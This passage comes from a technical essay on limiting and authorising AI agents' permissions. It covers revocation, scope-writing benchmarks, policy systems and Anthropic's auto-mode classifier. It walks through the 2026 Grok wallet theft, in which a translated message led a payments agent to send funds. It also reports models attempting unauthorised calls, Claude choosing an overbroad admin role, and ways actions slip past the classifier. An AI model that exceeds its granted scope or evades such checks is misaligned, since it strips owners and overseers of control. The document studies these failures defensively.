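This set is always part of C, so whoever reviews C at the start has seen everything the agent could ever do under the grant. The check against Vₜ can account for money already spent, a revoked grant or a cancelled contract. In Schrock's design, the signed grant is the ceiling and the fresh check uses the store's records.

The combination doesn't help when changed conditions call for more authority. If the cleaning firm's bill rises above the agent's limit for a good reason, the service refuses the payment, and a person has to approve a wider scope. The fresh check also depends on someone recording the relevant change. If the company dismisses the firm but nobody updates the payment service, the service will still pay the firm on Tuesday.

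If a language model performs the fresh check, a deceptive message may mislead it, but the agent still can't exceed C. A tight ceiling is therefore most valuable when the fresh check is unreliable.

### What a fresh check costs

The payment service can check a chain of signed tokens without contacting anyone, but to check a shared total it has to contact the store that holds it. If the store is down, the service has to refuse valid payments or risk accepting ones it should refuse. If the store is unavailable 1 per cent of the time and an agent makes 20 payments at unrelated moments, the chance that at least one meets an outage is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

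Bucci recommends refusing by default, with planned exceptions for cases such as emergency access, where a refusal could do more harm than a mistaken approval. Muruaga's gateway refuses any action it can't log. Muruaga found that it made 99 per cent of its decisions within 0.24 milliseconds, but that figure excludes the network delays that a shared store would add.

An agent that works offline can't get a fresh check. The company could deduct 100 of the 500 euros from the main budget and set them aside for that agent. Total spending would stay within 500 euros as long as only one offline device could spend the 100 euros, but the company couldn't take them back until the device reconnected or the grant expired.

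A device with an unreliable connection could instead use a lease, a short period during which it may act without asking. Schrock requires the company to state how long a device could act on outdated permission, which is the time left on the lease plus the possible clock error and the enforcement delay. With 40 seconds left on the lease, a clock error of 2 seconds and a delay of 1 second, the device could keep spending for 43 seconds after the company revoked its grant. Schrock's prototype doesn't yet support leases.

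### What revocation can stop

The effect of revoking a grant depends on how far each payment has got. If the bookkeeper revokes the assistant's grant before the assistant reserves any money, the store refuses the reservation. If she revokes it after the reservation but before admission, Schrock's rules stop the payment and free the money. The prototype doesn't yet implement this rule, because it checks for revocation only when an agent reserves money.

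Once the store has admitted a payment, revoking the grant doesn't cancel the payment, and only the bank might still be able to. If the outcome is unknown, revocation prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one went through. Information is even harder to recover. As Zhou and Zhang note, the company can stop the assistant from reading more contracts, but it can't withdraw an e-mail that a competitor has already received.

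A revocation and a payment request can also arrive at almost the same time. Bucci considers this race unavoidable. A shared store can at least put the two in a definite order, so the company knows afterwards whether the payment came first.

The company also has to decide what happens to agents further down the chain when it revokes a grant. Suppose it revokes the assistant's grant after the assistant has given the second agent 200 euros. In Schrock's "direct" mode, the second agent keeps the money. In "cascade" mode, it can't start any new payments. Direct mode makes sense if the assistant's job has simply ended, while cascade mode is safer if an attacker has taken control of the assistant. But the company has to choose the mode when it creates the grant, before it knows why it might revoke the grant. Cascade seems safer for payments, since a wrongly stopped payment is usually easier to correct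 than a wrongly made one.

For emergencies, Schrock adds a freeze that stops all new payments in part of the system. A monitoring program may hold a permission that lets it impose the freeze but not lift it. Lifting the freeze doesn't revive earlier reservations, so the agents have to request them again.

### When the agent itself changes

A grant can stay the same while the agent that received it changes. Morrow (2026), writing on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list about digital credentials, asked what should happen if an agent uses its token after a model upgrade, in a new session, or after context compaction, in which software shortens the agent's record of earlier work to make room for more. The agent might then interpret its limits differently. The question probably came from an AI agent, because in another message the same day Morrow agreed to wait until the list had decided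 whether it wanted AI agents to participate.

Morrow proposed recording the agent's behaviour when someone grants the authority. Before accepting the token, a service would check that the agent's current behaviour was close enough to that record.

In his reply, Karp (2026) pointed out that people change too, for example after a sleepless night or a quarrel at home. But he said that a person persists, whereas someone can shut an agent down and start another model under the same identity. He concluded that the trust relationship is with the human who gave the agent its task. Dalugoda (2026), whose company is developing a delegation protocol called HDP, agreed. HDP logs the agent's observed state when authority passes along the chain, but it doesn't police changes in behaviour.

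Karp's answer is more useful for establishing who is responsible than for deciding whether a service should accept the next payment. The bookkeeper may be responsible for an agent whose new model misreads invoices, but the company would still prefer that the agent not pay those invoices. Morrow's proposal would address this directly if anyone could measure how far an agent's behaviour had shifted, but Morrow doesn't explain how in the message. Bucci calls the agent's reliability at the moment of action an unsolved problem and leaves it out of the threat model.

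A model upgrade is easier to handle than a general change in behaviour. The company could name the model version in the grant and require a new grant after an upgrade, if the payment service could reliably check which version was running. This would cause little disruption for a grant that lasts until Friday. Requiring a new grant after every context compaction would be more disruptive, since compaction can happen several times during one long task.

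The limits outside the agent still apply in either case. If compaction removes every mention of the 500-euro limit, the store still refuses a payment that would exceed it. But if compaction removes the note that the assistant has already paid the cleaning firm's 180-euro invoice, the assistant may pay it again. A store that tracks only the total would allow the second payment, because the total would be just 360 euros.

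## The Grok and Bankr wallet theft of May 2026

On 4 May 2026, an attacker on the social network X obtained 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth roughly 174,000 dollars, from a wallet assigned to Grok, the language model that xAI runs as an account on X. The attacker did not steal a password or a private key. Bankrbot, an AI agent that makes crypto payments on instructions posted on X, sent the money because of a reply Grok had published. A spending limit or a list of approved payees could have stopped the payment, but apparently neither was in force.

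### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that in March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new coin for Bankr to create, and Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB. CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* reports that Grok's wallet collected more than half a million dollars in fees from trading in such coins. Bankr knew of the danger 14 months before the theft, when its anonymous founder, 0xDeployer, stopped Bankrbot from responding to Grok, which was "not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

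Sources differ on who controls the wallet. Bankr says, in a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr holds no keys. 0xDeployer adds that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. But the documentation of Base, the blockchain that recorded the theft, says that Bankr stores and manages the keys of the wallets it offers to agents. The *bankrbot case study* from Privy, a wallet software company, describes wallets, kept on a server, that BankrBot can use on the account holder's behalf. These descriptions may concern different products, or Privy may keep the keys while BankrBot has standing permission to use them.

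Under any of these interpretations, Bankrbot could move the money after reading a post from Grok's account. Grok therefore had authority over the wallet without holding its key, and anyone who could influence what Grok posted had some of that authority too.

### Which steps the evidence supports

Most reports describe four steps:

1. The attacker sends Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership NFT (a unique digital item recorded on a blockchain), and Bankr's rules then let the wallet make transfers.
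2. The attacker posts a message in Morse code and asks Grok to translate it.
3. Grok publishes the translation, which is a payment order addressed to Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot carries out the order.

The payment in step 4 is certain. Bankrbot announced it on X, and John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* gives the transaction's identifier and block number, so anyone can look it up. Bankr's statement also confirms that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the order. The Morse code is less certain, because the attacker deleted the post. CryptoSlate could not review it for *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, and John writes that nobody has recovered the exact text. The encoding matters little for the question of permissions, because Bankrbot acted on Grok's reply in plain English.

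It is unclear what role the NFT played. John cites a user on X for the claim that it unlocked transfers. Grok also posted that the attack followed the arrival of the NFT, but a language model's post about itself may only repeat what other people have written. BeInCrypto and John describe the NFT as a gift from the attacker. CryptoSlate writes that the attacker found it in the wallet before the attack, and treats it as only part of the explanation. The Bankr statement quoted by BeInCrypto does not mention the NFT.

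In June 2026, Bankr stated on its support page that the original Club NFTs are commemorative and do not grant membership. Either Bankr changed the rule, perhaps because of the theft, or the NFT never had the reported effect.

The public incident records don't settle the matter. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* uses "reportedly" for the NFT and for most of the other steps. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) doesn't mention the NFT, and its text is labeled as AI-generated. Both records draw on news coverage, so their agreement with it provides little additional evidence.

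Estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to the often-repeated figure of $200,000. BeInCrypto and John both put the value at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer.

The attacker quickly sold the coins. 0xDeployer later said 80 per cent of the funds had come back, which would leave about 35,000 dollars missing from a total of 174,000. 24tv.ua's *Хакеры обманули Grok с помощью азбуки Морзе* reports that blockchain records showed the money returning to Grok's wallet as other cryptocurrencies. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker reportedly kept some DRB as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the coin's community, rejects the idea of a reward and calls the case theft. It says the attacker offered to return the 80 per cent only after the community had obtained his personal details.

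### Permissions that an outsider can enlarge

If the NFT did unlock transfers, Bankr had made the wallet's permissions depend on its contents. Anyone can add to those contents, because the recipient of an NFT normally doesn't have to accept it. Under a scope such as "check balances, and make transfers if the wallet holds a membership", a stranger could let the agent make transfers by sending the wallet a membership, without changing the scope's wording.

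The bookkeeper would make the same mistake by letting the finance assistant pay any firm on the supplier list if firms could add themselves to that list through a web form. A firm could then make itself eligible for payment without anyone changing the assistant's credential.

Strangers can use any permission given to an agent that follows their requests. This makes it risky to tie the agent's access to a membership, though doing so is reasonable for a person, who can only gain from a free membership.

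### Public text treated as the owner's order

The other fault was that Bankrbot treated an order from Grok's account as a decision by the wallet's owner. Grok writes replies for anyone who asks, so a post from its account doesn't show who wants the payment. This made Bankrbot the attacker's confused deputy. The attack didn't require Grok to malfunction, because translating a message is ordinary work for a language model.

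0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but that Bankr lost the block when it rewrote the agent. After the theft, Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account. This protects only one wallet, and any other account on which a language model answers strangers could have the same problem. Accepting orders only through a channel that the wallet's owner controls would be safer.

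Bankr also pointed owners to three optional controls. Restricted API keys and lists of permitted network addresses apply to programs that call Bankr directly, so they would not have affected an order in a reply on X. The third control stops Bankrbot from acting on replies. It would have prevented the theft, but someone has to switch it on, and according to Bankr, nobody at xAI was looking after the wallet.

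If the reports about the NFT are right, the theft required both the NFT and Bankrbot's trust in Grok's posts, because without the NFT the wallet would have had no permission to fulfil the order. If the NFT had no effect, Bankrbot's trust was enough on its own.

### Whether this was self-elevation

The theft wasn't self-elevation, which requires an agent to increase its own authority. No account of the theft describes Grok asking for the NFT, changing a setting or altering a credential. A stranger either supplied the NFT or found it already in the wallet, and Bankr's rules widened Grok's permissions. Even so, Grok's authority may well have grown without the consent of anyone entitled to extend it.

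A company that watched only for agents trying to change their own permissions would have noticed nothing, because the agent did nothing to receive the gift. To catch the change, the company would have needed to record every change in an agent's permissions, whoever caused it.

An agent that bought its own membership would come closer to self-elevation. Bankr's support page tells users to subscribe by asking in chat and to pay in Bankr's own coin. If an agent with a funded wallet can make that request, a stranger might persuade it to, and the purchase would widen the agent's permissions.

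*Delegation Without Escalation* (Hasbini, 2026) describes the case as a permission that grew through a side channel, followed by an instruction that passed along a delegation chain without a scope check. The reported facts fit the side channel, but a delegation chain is harder to find in them. Checking each scope against the one before it works only if someone recorded an original scope, and there is no sign that anyone at xAI ever decided what Grok's wallet was for.

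### Four controls that might have stopped it

| Control | Step it would have stopped | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions fixed at creation | The NFT's unlocking of transfers | The wallet starts without permission to make transfers |
| Spending cap | The payment, or most of it | The cap also limits the total over time |
| List of approved recipients | The payment | A post can't add a recipient |
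| Owner's signature for each transfer | The payment | Grok can't produce the signature |

Fixing permissions at creation would have helped only if the NFT had the effect that the reports describe. If the wallet could already make transfers, fixing its permissions would have left that ability in place, so the starting permissions matter as much as the ban on changing them. Bankr's *Safety & Access Control* describes a read-only setting for API keys that blocks all transfers, but it is off by default.

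A spending cap would have limited the loss without anyone having to detect the deception. With a cap of 1,000 dollars a day, taking 174,000 dollars would have required 174 days. A cap only on individual transfers would have been weaker, since the attacker could have repeated the order. For a thinly traded coin, a cap set in dollars also needs a reliable price, because more coins fit under the cap when the price falls.

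*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compares the theft with an accident in which the agent Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all of its roughly 52 million tokens. The stranger had asked for about $320, and the agent's operator put the loss at about $450,000. A cap on transfer amounts would have limited the loss in both cases, because it applies whether the cause is an attack or an error.

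A list of approved recipients would have stopped the payment, since the attacker's address would not have been on it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes comparing the recipient and the amount with a mandate registered in advance. To prevent a theft, the comparison has to happen before the payment, and the channel used to order payments must not let anyone add addresses to the list. But an agent limited to such a list can't pay anyone new, which would defeat the purpose of a wallet for tipping strangers.

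Requiring *the owner's signature for each transfer* would have prevented the theft if a person had to sign with a key outside Grok's reach. But under Bankr's rules, whoever controlled the X account effectively owned the wallet. If a confirmation posted from that account had counted as a signature, the attacker could have asked Grok to post one. Base's documentation describes a safer arrangement for trades, in which the agent prepares the trade, gives the user a link, and waits for the user to approve it.

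The signature must also cover the recipient and the amount, as in the payment mandates. *Signed but Unbound* (2026), a study of signed payments on Base, finds that when the payer signs both, whoever submits the payment can't divert the money but can still submit it at any time before it expires. In 98.7 per cent of the 26,653 events sampled, the payment was of a type that anyone with a copy could submit.

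Of the four controls, a list of recipients with a cap on the total seems the best choice for a wallet that nobody watches, because it doesn't depend on the disputed NFT or need a person to be available. None of the four would have corrected Bankrbot's mistake about whose order it was carrying out.

### The same weakness in agent frameworks

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's chosen actions to tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether common frameworks check those actions before carrying them out. The study distinguishes two controls. *Capability gating* determines which tools an agent has, such as one that issues refunds. *Per-call authorisation* determines whether this refund, of this amount to this account, is allowed. ("Capability" here means only that a tool is available. A capability in Dennis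 and Van Horn's sense would also specify the resource.)

Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, all three limit the available tools, but none checks whether the particular values in a call are allowed. A framework may verify an account number's format, but an attacker's account number would also pass that check. Developers can add a check for whether the values are allowed.

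To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. No real money was involved. LangChain carried out the call, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the identical LangChain call through ScopeGate, a program that applies these checks in order:

1. The policy lists the tool.
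2. Restricted values, such as the payee's account, are on an approved list.
3. The amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A call that needs protection against accidental repetition has an identifier for that purpose.

ScopeGate refuses the call if any check fails or causes an error. It refused the redirected payout at the second check because the attacker's account was not on the list.

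In further tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared calls that tried to evade its rules. A language model that received the reasons for each refusal then had 40 rounds to try to get around the rules. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. ScopeGate also refused all ten unauthorised payouts attempted by an agent running on Latam-GPT.

The prepared calls exposed an error in an earlier prototype, which let a call through when the amount was NaN ("not a number"). A rule that refuses only amounts above a ceiling accepts NaN, because the test of whether NaN is greater than the ceiling is always false. The current version requires a finite number within the permitted range.

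ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to establish that it rarely refuses them. A program that refused one legitimate call in five would still refuse none in ten independent trials about 11 per cent of the time.

The study also draws on a separate test of how often 27 models attempt an unauthorised call after reading hostile text. The 12 cheaper models did so in 60.3 per cent of trials on average, against 18.9 per cent for the 15 flagship models. The test environment blocked any real effect, so these figures measure attempts rather than successful thefts. Rates varied widely between models, with high rates in both groups, and the comparison has no confidence interval. Mellafe Zuvic chose the cheaper group by cost and suitability for heavy use, without evidence of which models companies deploy.

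One researcher did all of this work and also wrote ScopeGate and the attack texts. The paired tests of different wordings used single-turn conversations and delivered the hostile text in only one way. The review of Stripe's toolkit did not cover Stripe's server software, which may make further checks. The finding about the frameworks' defaults is stronger than the percentages, because anyone can check it by reading the same versions of the code.

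ScopeGate would have refused the payment from Grok's wallet if its policy had contained a fixed list of recipients. Mellafe Zuvic also requires the policy to come from data that the operator controls, which would rule out permissions that depend on a stranger's NFT. But none of ScopeGate's checks establishes who wanted the payment, so a stranger could still have used Grok to order a payment below the ceiling to an approved recipient. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so if the application gave every order a new identifier, the stranger could have repeated the payment until the wallet was empty.

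## Can a model write the right scope before the task starts?

Every control that might have protected Grok's wallet requires someone to write down what the agent may do. That is manageable for a wallet that makes one kind of payment, but an assistant gets dozens of different requests a day, and nobody will write a scope by hand for each one. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can write the scope from the request.

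*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic tasks for coding agents that work in a terminal. For each task, the model gets the instruction and the terminal environment, and must state which files the agent may read, write or execute. Each task has human-reviewed labels for the correct permissions, and programs that check whether the task succeeds and whether an attack succeeds. Comparing the model's permissions with the labels alone could mislead, because they can match almost all the labels and still omit a file the task needs to run.

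### Two errors in the same policy

Yan and colleagues found that leading models often leave out permissions that the commands need while granting others that are unused or sensitive.

Take an invented task. The bookkeeper asks a coding agent to run `summary.py`, a script that turns September's invoices into a report, and a model writes the policy:

| File | The task needs | The model grants |
|---|---|---|
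| `python3` | execute | execute |
| `summary.py` | read | read |
| `invoices/september.csv` | read | read |
| `rates.csv` | read | nothing |
| `reports/september.txt` | write | write |
| `.env` | nothing | read |

The request doesn't mention `rates.csv`, but the script opens it to convert foreign invoices into euros. The `.env` file holds passwords. Many scripts need such a file, but this one doesn't. When the agent runs the script, the script stops because it can't get the exchange rates, and the task fails. If one invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to copy all passwords into the report, the attack can still succeed, because the agent is allowed to read `.env` and write the report.

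A stricter setting doesn't fix this policy. Removing permissions can reduce the excess (permissions granted but not needed) but never the omissions (permissions needed but not granted), and adding permissions does the reverse. A stricter model might drop `.env`, but the policy would still lack `rates.csv`. If the model ranks `.env` as more likely to be necessary than `rates.csv`, no cut-off on that ranking can include `rates.csv` and exclude `.env`.

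More reasoning before the answer didn't solve the problem either. Each model failed more consistently in its own way, which Yan and colleagues call an "authorization attractor". Some models settled on broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others on tight policies that broke the task. A company therefore needs to know whether its model tends to grant too much access or too little, since it can't expect more reasoning to correct the error.

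### Covering the task first, then tightening

Yan and colleagues blame the single answer, in which the model has to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one. Their alternative, Sufficiency-Tightness Decomposition, has two steps:

1. Simulate the task from start to finish and grant everything it seems to require.
2. Audit each granted entry, asking whether the task gives a reason for it and whether it is sensitive.

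In the invoice example, the simulation reaches the line where the script opens `rates.csv` and adds that file to the policy. It may also keep `.env`. The audit then finds that no simulated step uses `.env` and that the file holds passwords, so it removes the entry. The policy now matches what the task needs. The order matters because the audit examines only entries that the simulation granted, so it can't restore a file that the simulation missed.

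The method raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8 per cent for models that tend towards tight policies. It also reduced successful attacks for every model tested. So the two errors are at least partly separable, and a developer can reduce both without changing the model.

Training can help too. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to write scopes for the sub-agents it hands work to. In one of its cases, the main agent has to decide whether satellite images, survey data and legal documents justify a reported change to a boundary. The untrained model gave each of three sub-agents a whole folder and three tools, one for reading files and two for searching:

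| Sub-agent | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Image analyst | All of `imagery/` | Two scene files and a metadata file |
| Survey analyst | All of `survey/` | A satellite-positioning trace, the survey data and a standards file |
| Legal analyst | All of `docs/` | The legal definition of the boundary |

The trained model granted only the reading tool, and the agents still completed the task. The two scores for tool and workspace permissions rose from 60.0 and 63.3 per cent to 100 per cent. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the method, and it is easy because the file names show what each analyst needs.

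### Permissions depend on the plan

Simulating a task only works if the model can predict how the agent will carry it out. Often it can't, because the agent chooses its plan as it learns more. Zhou and Zhang therefore compare the grant with the plan. If A(plan) is the set of permissions a plan needs and G is the grant, the agent may follow the plan only if

A(plan) ⊆ G.

In their example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process those records locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose both reports would be accurate and complete. In simplified form, the plans need:

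- A(local) = {read the approved records, run a local analysis}
- A(hosted) = {read the broader dataset, send data to the service}

If G contains only the permissions for the local plan, the assistant can finish the report without asking for more. But if it proposes the hosted plan first, a program that trims unnecessary permissions will remove nothing, because that plan needs all of them. The assistant would then have the least privilege for that plan, but more than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent first look for an adequate plan within G. If it finds none, it can ask for a wider grant, offer a reduced result or ask the user what they meant.

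Sometimes there is no least intrusive plan. One plan may need sensitive files on the user's computer while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company, and people can reasonably disagree about which is worse. The same problem can arise within one plan. If an invoice is in both the bookkeeper's own files and a shared folder, the agent could get it with permission to read either all her files or the whole folder. Neither permission includes the other, so there are two minimal scopes and no single correct answer to score a model against. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies such cases and notes that the creators of the ToolPrivBench benchmark discarded scenarios where it was unclear which option had more privilege. Scores on the remaining scenarios may therefore make the problem look more clear-cut than it is.

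*Aletheia* (2026) runs a task to test whether it needs the permissions requested by a code repository's rules, using the task's functional tests to decide whether the result is acceptable. A successful run without a permission shows that the task can be done without it, but the agent may have taken a different route that needs a more dangerous permission.

### When to write the scope

A model that has explored the repository can better predict which files the task needs, but it may also have read an attacker's instructions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) avoids this risk by having the model predict the scope before it receives any repository text or tool output. The host, the program that runs the agent, validates the prediction and turns it into a ceiling on authority for the whole task. The main agent can give sub-agents only authority within that ceiling. Hostile text in a file therefore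 can't raise the ceiling, but the model has to guess which files exist. In the invoice task, it would have no information about `rates.csv`.

Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages instead. The user first authorises limited exploration, the agent uses what it learns to choose a plan, and any expansion becomes a separate request. For the invoice task, the first stage could let the agent list the folder and read `summary.py` but not `.env`. *Lingering Authority* (2026) also ends each expansion once the agent no longer needs it. In its example, a coding agent starts with access to one interface file, a test for it and the command that runs the test. It gets access to the serialization code, which converts data for storage or transmission, only for the part of the job that requires it. The agent may still remember the file's name afterwards, but it needs a new grant to open the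 file again.

Granting permissions in stages makes the first scope less critical, because an agent that lacks a permission can request it instead of failing. The effects of fixed limits are harder to predict. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model.

### Three ways to derive a scope

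*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a proposed plan and chooses permissions that cover its tool calls. Some OAuth permissions include others. For example, permission to edit a calendar includes permission to read it. When several selections would cover the plan, MiniScope gives each permission a weight and looks for the selection with the lowest total. It does this by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each permission is either included or left out. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides between the bookkeeper's files and the shared folder. MiniScope takes the plan as given, so it would select the permissions for the hosted analysis service if the plan used that service.

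*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tools and their arguments, and the rules can change during the task. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes an update after each tool result. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then compares the old and new rules. An update that narrows the agent's permissions takes effect at once, while one that expands them needs approval.

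In their example, a user asks the agent to do what an e-mail from Alice lists as the week's tasks:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail. The list asks for a summary of recent e-mails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service.
2. The model proposes adding three tools, to read recent e-mails, look up the Slack account and post there. The solver identifies an expansion, and the approver accepts it.
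3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The new policy allows posts only to that name. This is a narrowing, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If this fools the model into proposing permission to send e-mail, the solver identifies another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

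The solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. Alice's list and the attacker's instruction both reach the agent in e-mails, and both lead to a request for more permissions. Steps 2 and 4 therefore depend entirely on the approver, which can be a person, a setting that refuses every expansion, or one that accepts them all. The solver also has to treat a swap as an expansion. If an update replaced the Slack permission with one for e-mail, the new policy would be neither wider nor narrower than the old one, but it would allow calls that nobody had approved.

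Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on Agent Security Bench. On AgentDojo, 6 per cent of updates needed approval. A long task has many updates, so the chance that it needs approval at some point is higher. If each task had five updates, and each update independently had a 6 per cent chance of needing approval, about 27 per cent of tasks would need a person's approval at least once.

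Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, dispense with a separate scope and treat the request itself as the grant. In their system, PAuth, a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. A language model at Chase independently translates the request into the call that Chase should expect:

`Chase.transfer(user, Citi, Citi.getBalance(user) / 4)`

They call this a *natural language slice*. Citi returns the balance in a signed envelope that records how it obtained the value, so the agent can't substitute another number. If the balance is 400 dollars, Chase accepts a payment of 100 dollars to Citi. It asks the user before paying 101 dollars or paying any other recipient. The model translates the request only once, and ordinary code makes the comparison. A fixed scope can't express this amount because nobody knows the balance in advance. A general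 limit of 500 dollars would let the agent pay 499 dollars when the user had asked for 100.

Sharma and colleagues' test set is also named AuthBench, but it is separate from the set of 120 terminal tasks. It contains 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. The adversarial calls change a value, use a different tool or skip a condition such as a budget check. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three tool calls, so confirming each call by hand would have been tedious.

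These results assume that each request is unambiguous, that the server's model translates it correctly and that the user reviews it carefully before submitting it. Surapani and colleagues object that slicing can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for a broader slice than the user intended. They would measure false refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Sharma and colleagues regard ambiguity as a separate problem, which an agent can reduce by restating the task for the user to confirm. They are right that OAuth grants too much even when a request is clear. But if Chase's model misreads an unclear request, the permission Chase enforces will be for the wrong payment.

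| System | Source of the scope | What it limits | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | A proposed plan | OAuth permissions | The plan and the costs |
| Progent | The request, then tool results | Tools and arguments | The first policy and every approval |
| PAuth | The wording of the request | Each call and its exact values | The wording and its translation |

PAuth seems best suited to payments and other requests whose result the user can specify. It is a poor fit for Alice's to-do list, because no server can work out the later calls before someone has read the e-mail. Progent handles that task, but only by asking for approval.

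### Who may approve a wider scope

Nobody can approve access they aren't entitled to give, so the finance assistant can't approve its own request for a wider scope. The bookkeeper can let the assistant pay a new supplier if the company lets her choose suppliers.

Text that an agent reads can supply facts without granting permission. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a report to a partner company's contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to find out that the contact is Alice, because this only fills in a detail of the existing grant. If a document contains an instruction to copy Bob as well, following it would widen the grant, so someone entitled to approve that has to decide. This is still true when a source can answer only "yes" or "no". If the question is whether a confidential draft may leave the company, the format of the answer is easy to check, but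 a "yes" counts as approval only if it comes from someone with the right to release the draft.

The user can settle some of these questions in advance, for example by letting the agent follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. Zhou and Zhang also suggest grouping related operations into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Otherwise, one decision by the user can lead to a long series of prompts.

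### What frequent prompts do to the approver

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent in August. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

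A controlled study commissioned by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. It used 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than they would be at work because they were in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, but that is a weaker explanation for the decline during a session.

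Users also grant permissions to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed anything written in Python or another general-purpose language, which in practice allows almost any command. A scope that starts narrow can therefore end up wider than a generous scope written deliberately.

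People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Anthropic, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may have rejected plans for being poor solutions as well as for being dangerous. Even so, the difference supports asking users to approve a plan and its permissions together, while they can still compare both with the goal.

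### Anthropic's permission classifier

Anthropic's auto mode replaces the prompts with a language model that acts as the approver. File reads and searches go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. A classifier examines most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text in a tool result doesn't reach it. A quick first stage clears most actions, and a second stage reasons about the ones the first flags.

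In one case at Anthropic, Claude chose a scope that was too broad. Someone had asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it picked a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode stopped the action after its classifier detected that the role didn't match the request.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 "overeager" actions from its employees' real sessions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The first stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent but also blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions by adding a second stage, which cut false blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

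In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work, but the classifier treated the request as permission. A model that writes a scope in advance faces the same difficulty, since it has to infer from a few words how far the user's permission extends.

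The newer figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the 17 per cent has improved. In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscriptions, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

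*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites an outside test with a much worse result, a miss rate of up to 81 per cent. In that test, 36.8 per cent of the actions never reached the classifier. An agent that would need approval to run a command can sometimes get the same effect by editing a file in the project folder, and auto mode lets such edits through. Anthropic justifies this exception by saying that users can review the edits later through version control, which keeps a history of changes. This works for source code, but the review comes too late if another program acts on the edited file straight away.

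## Do agents keep to the scope they are given?

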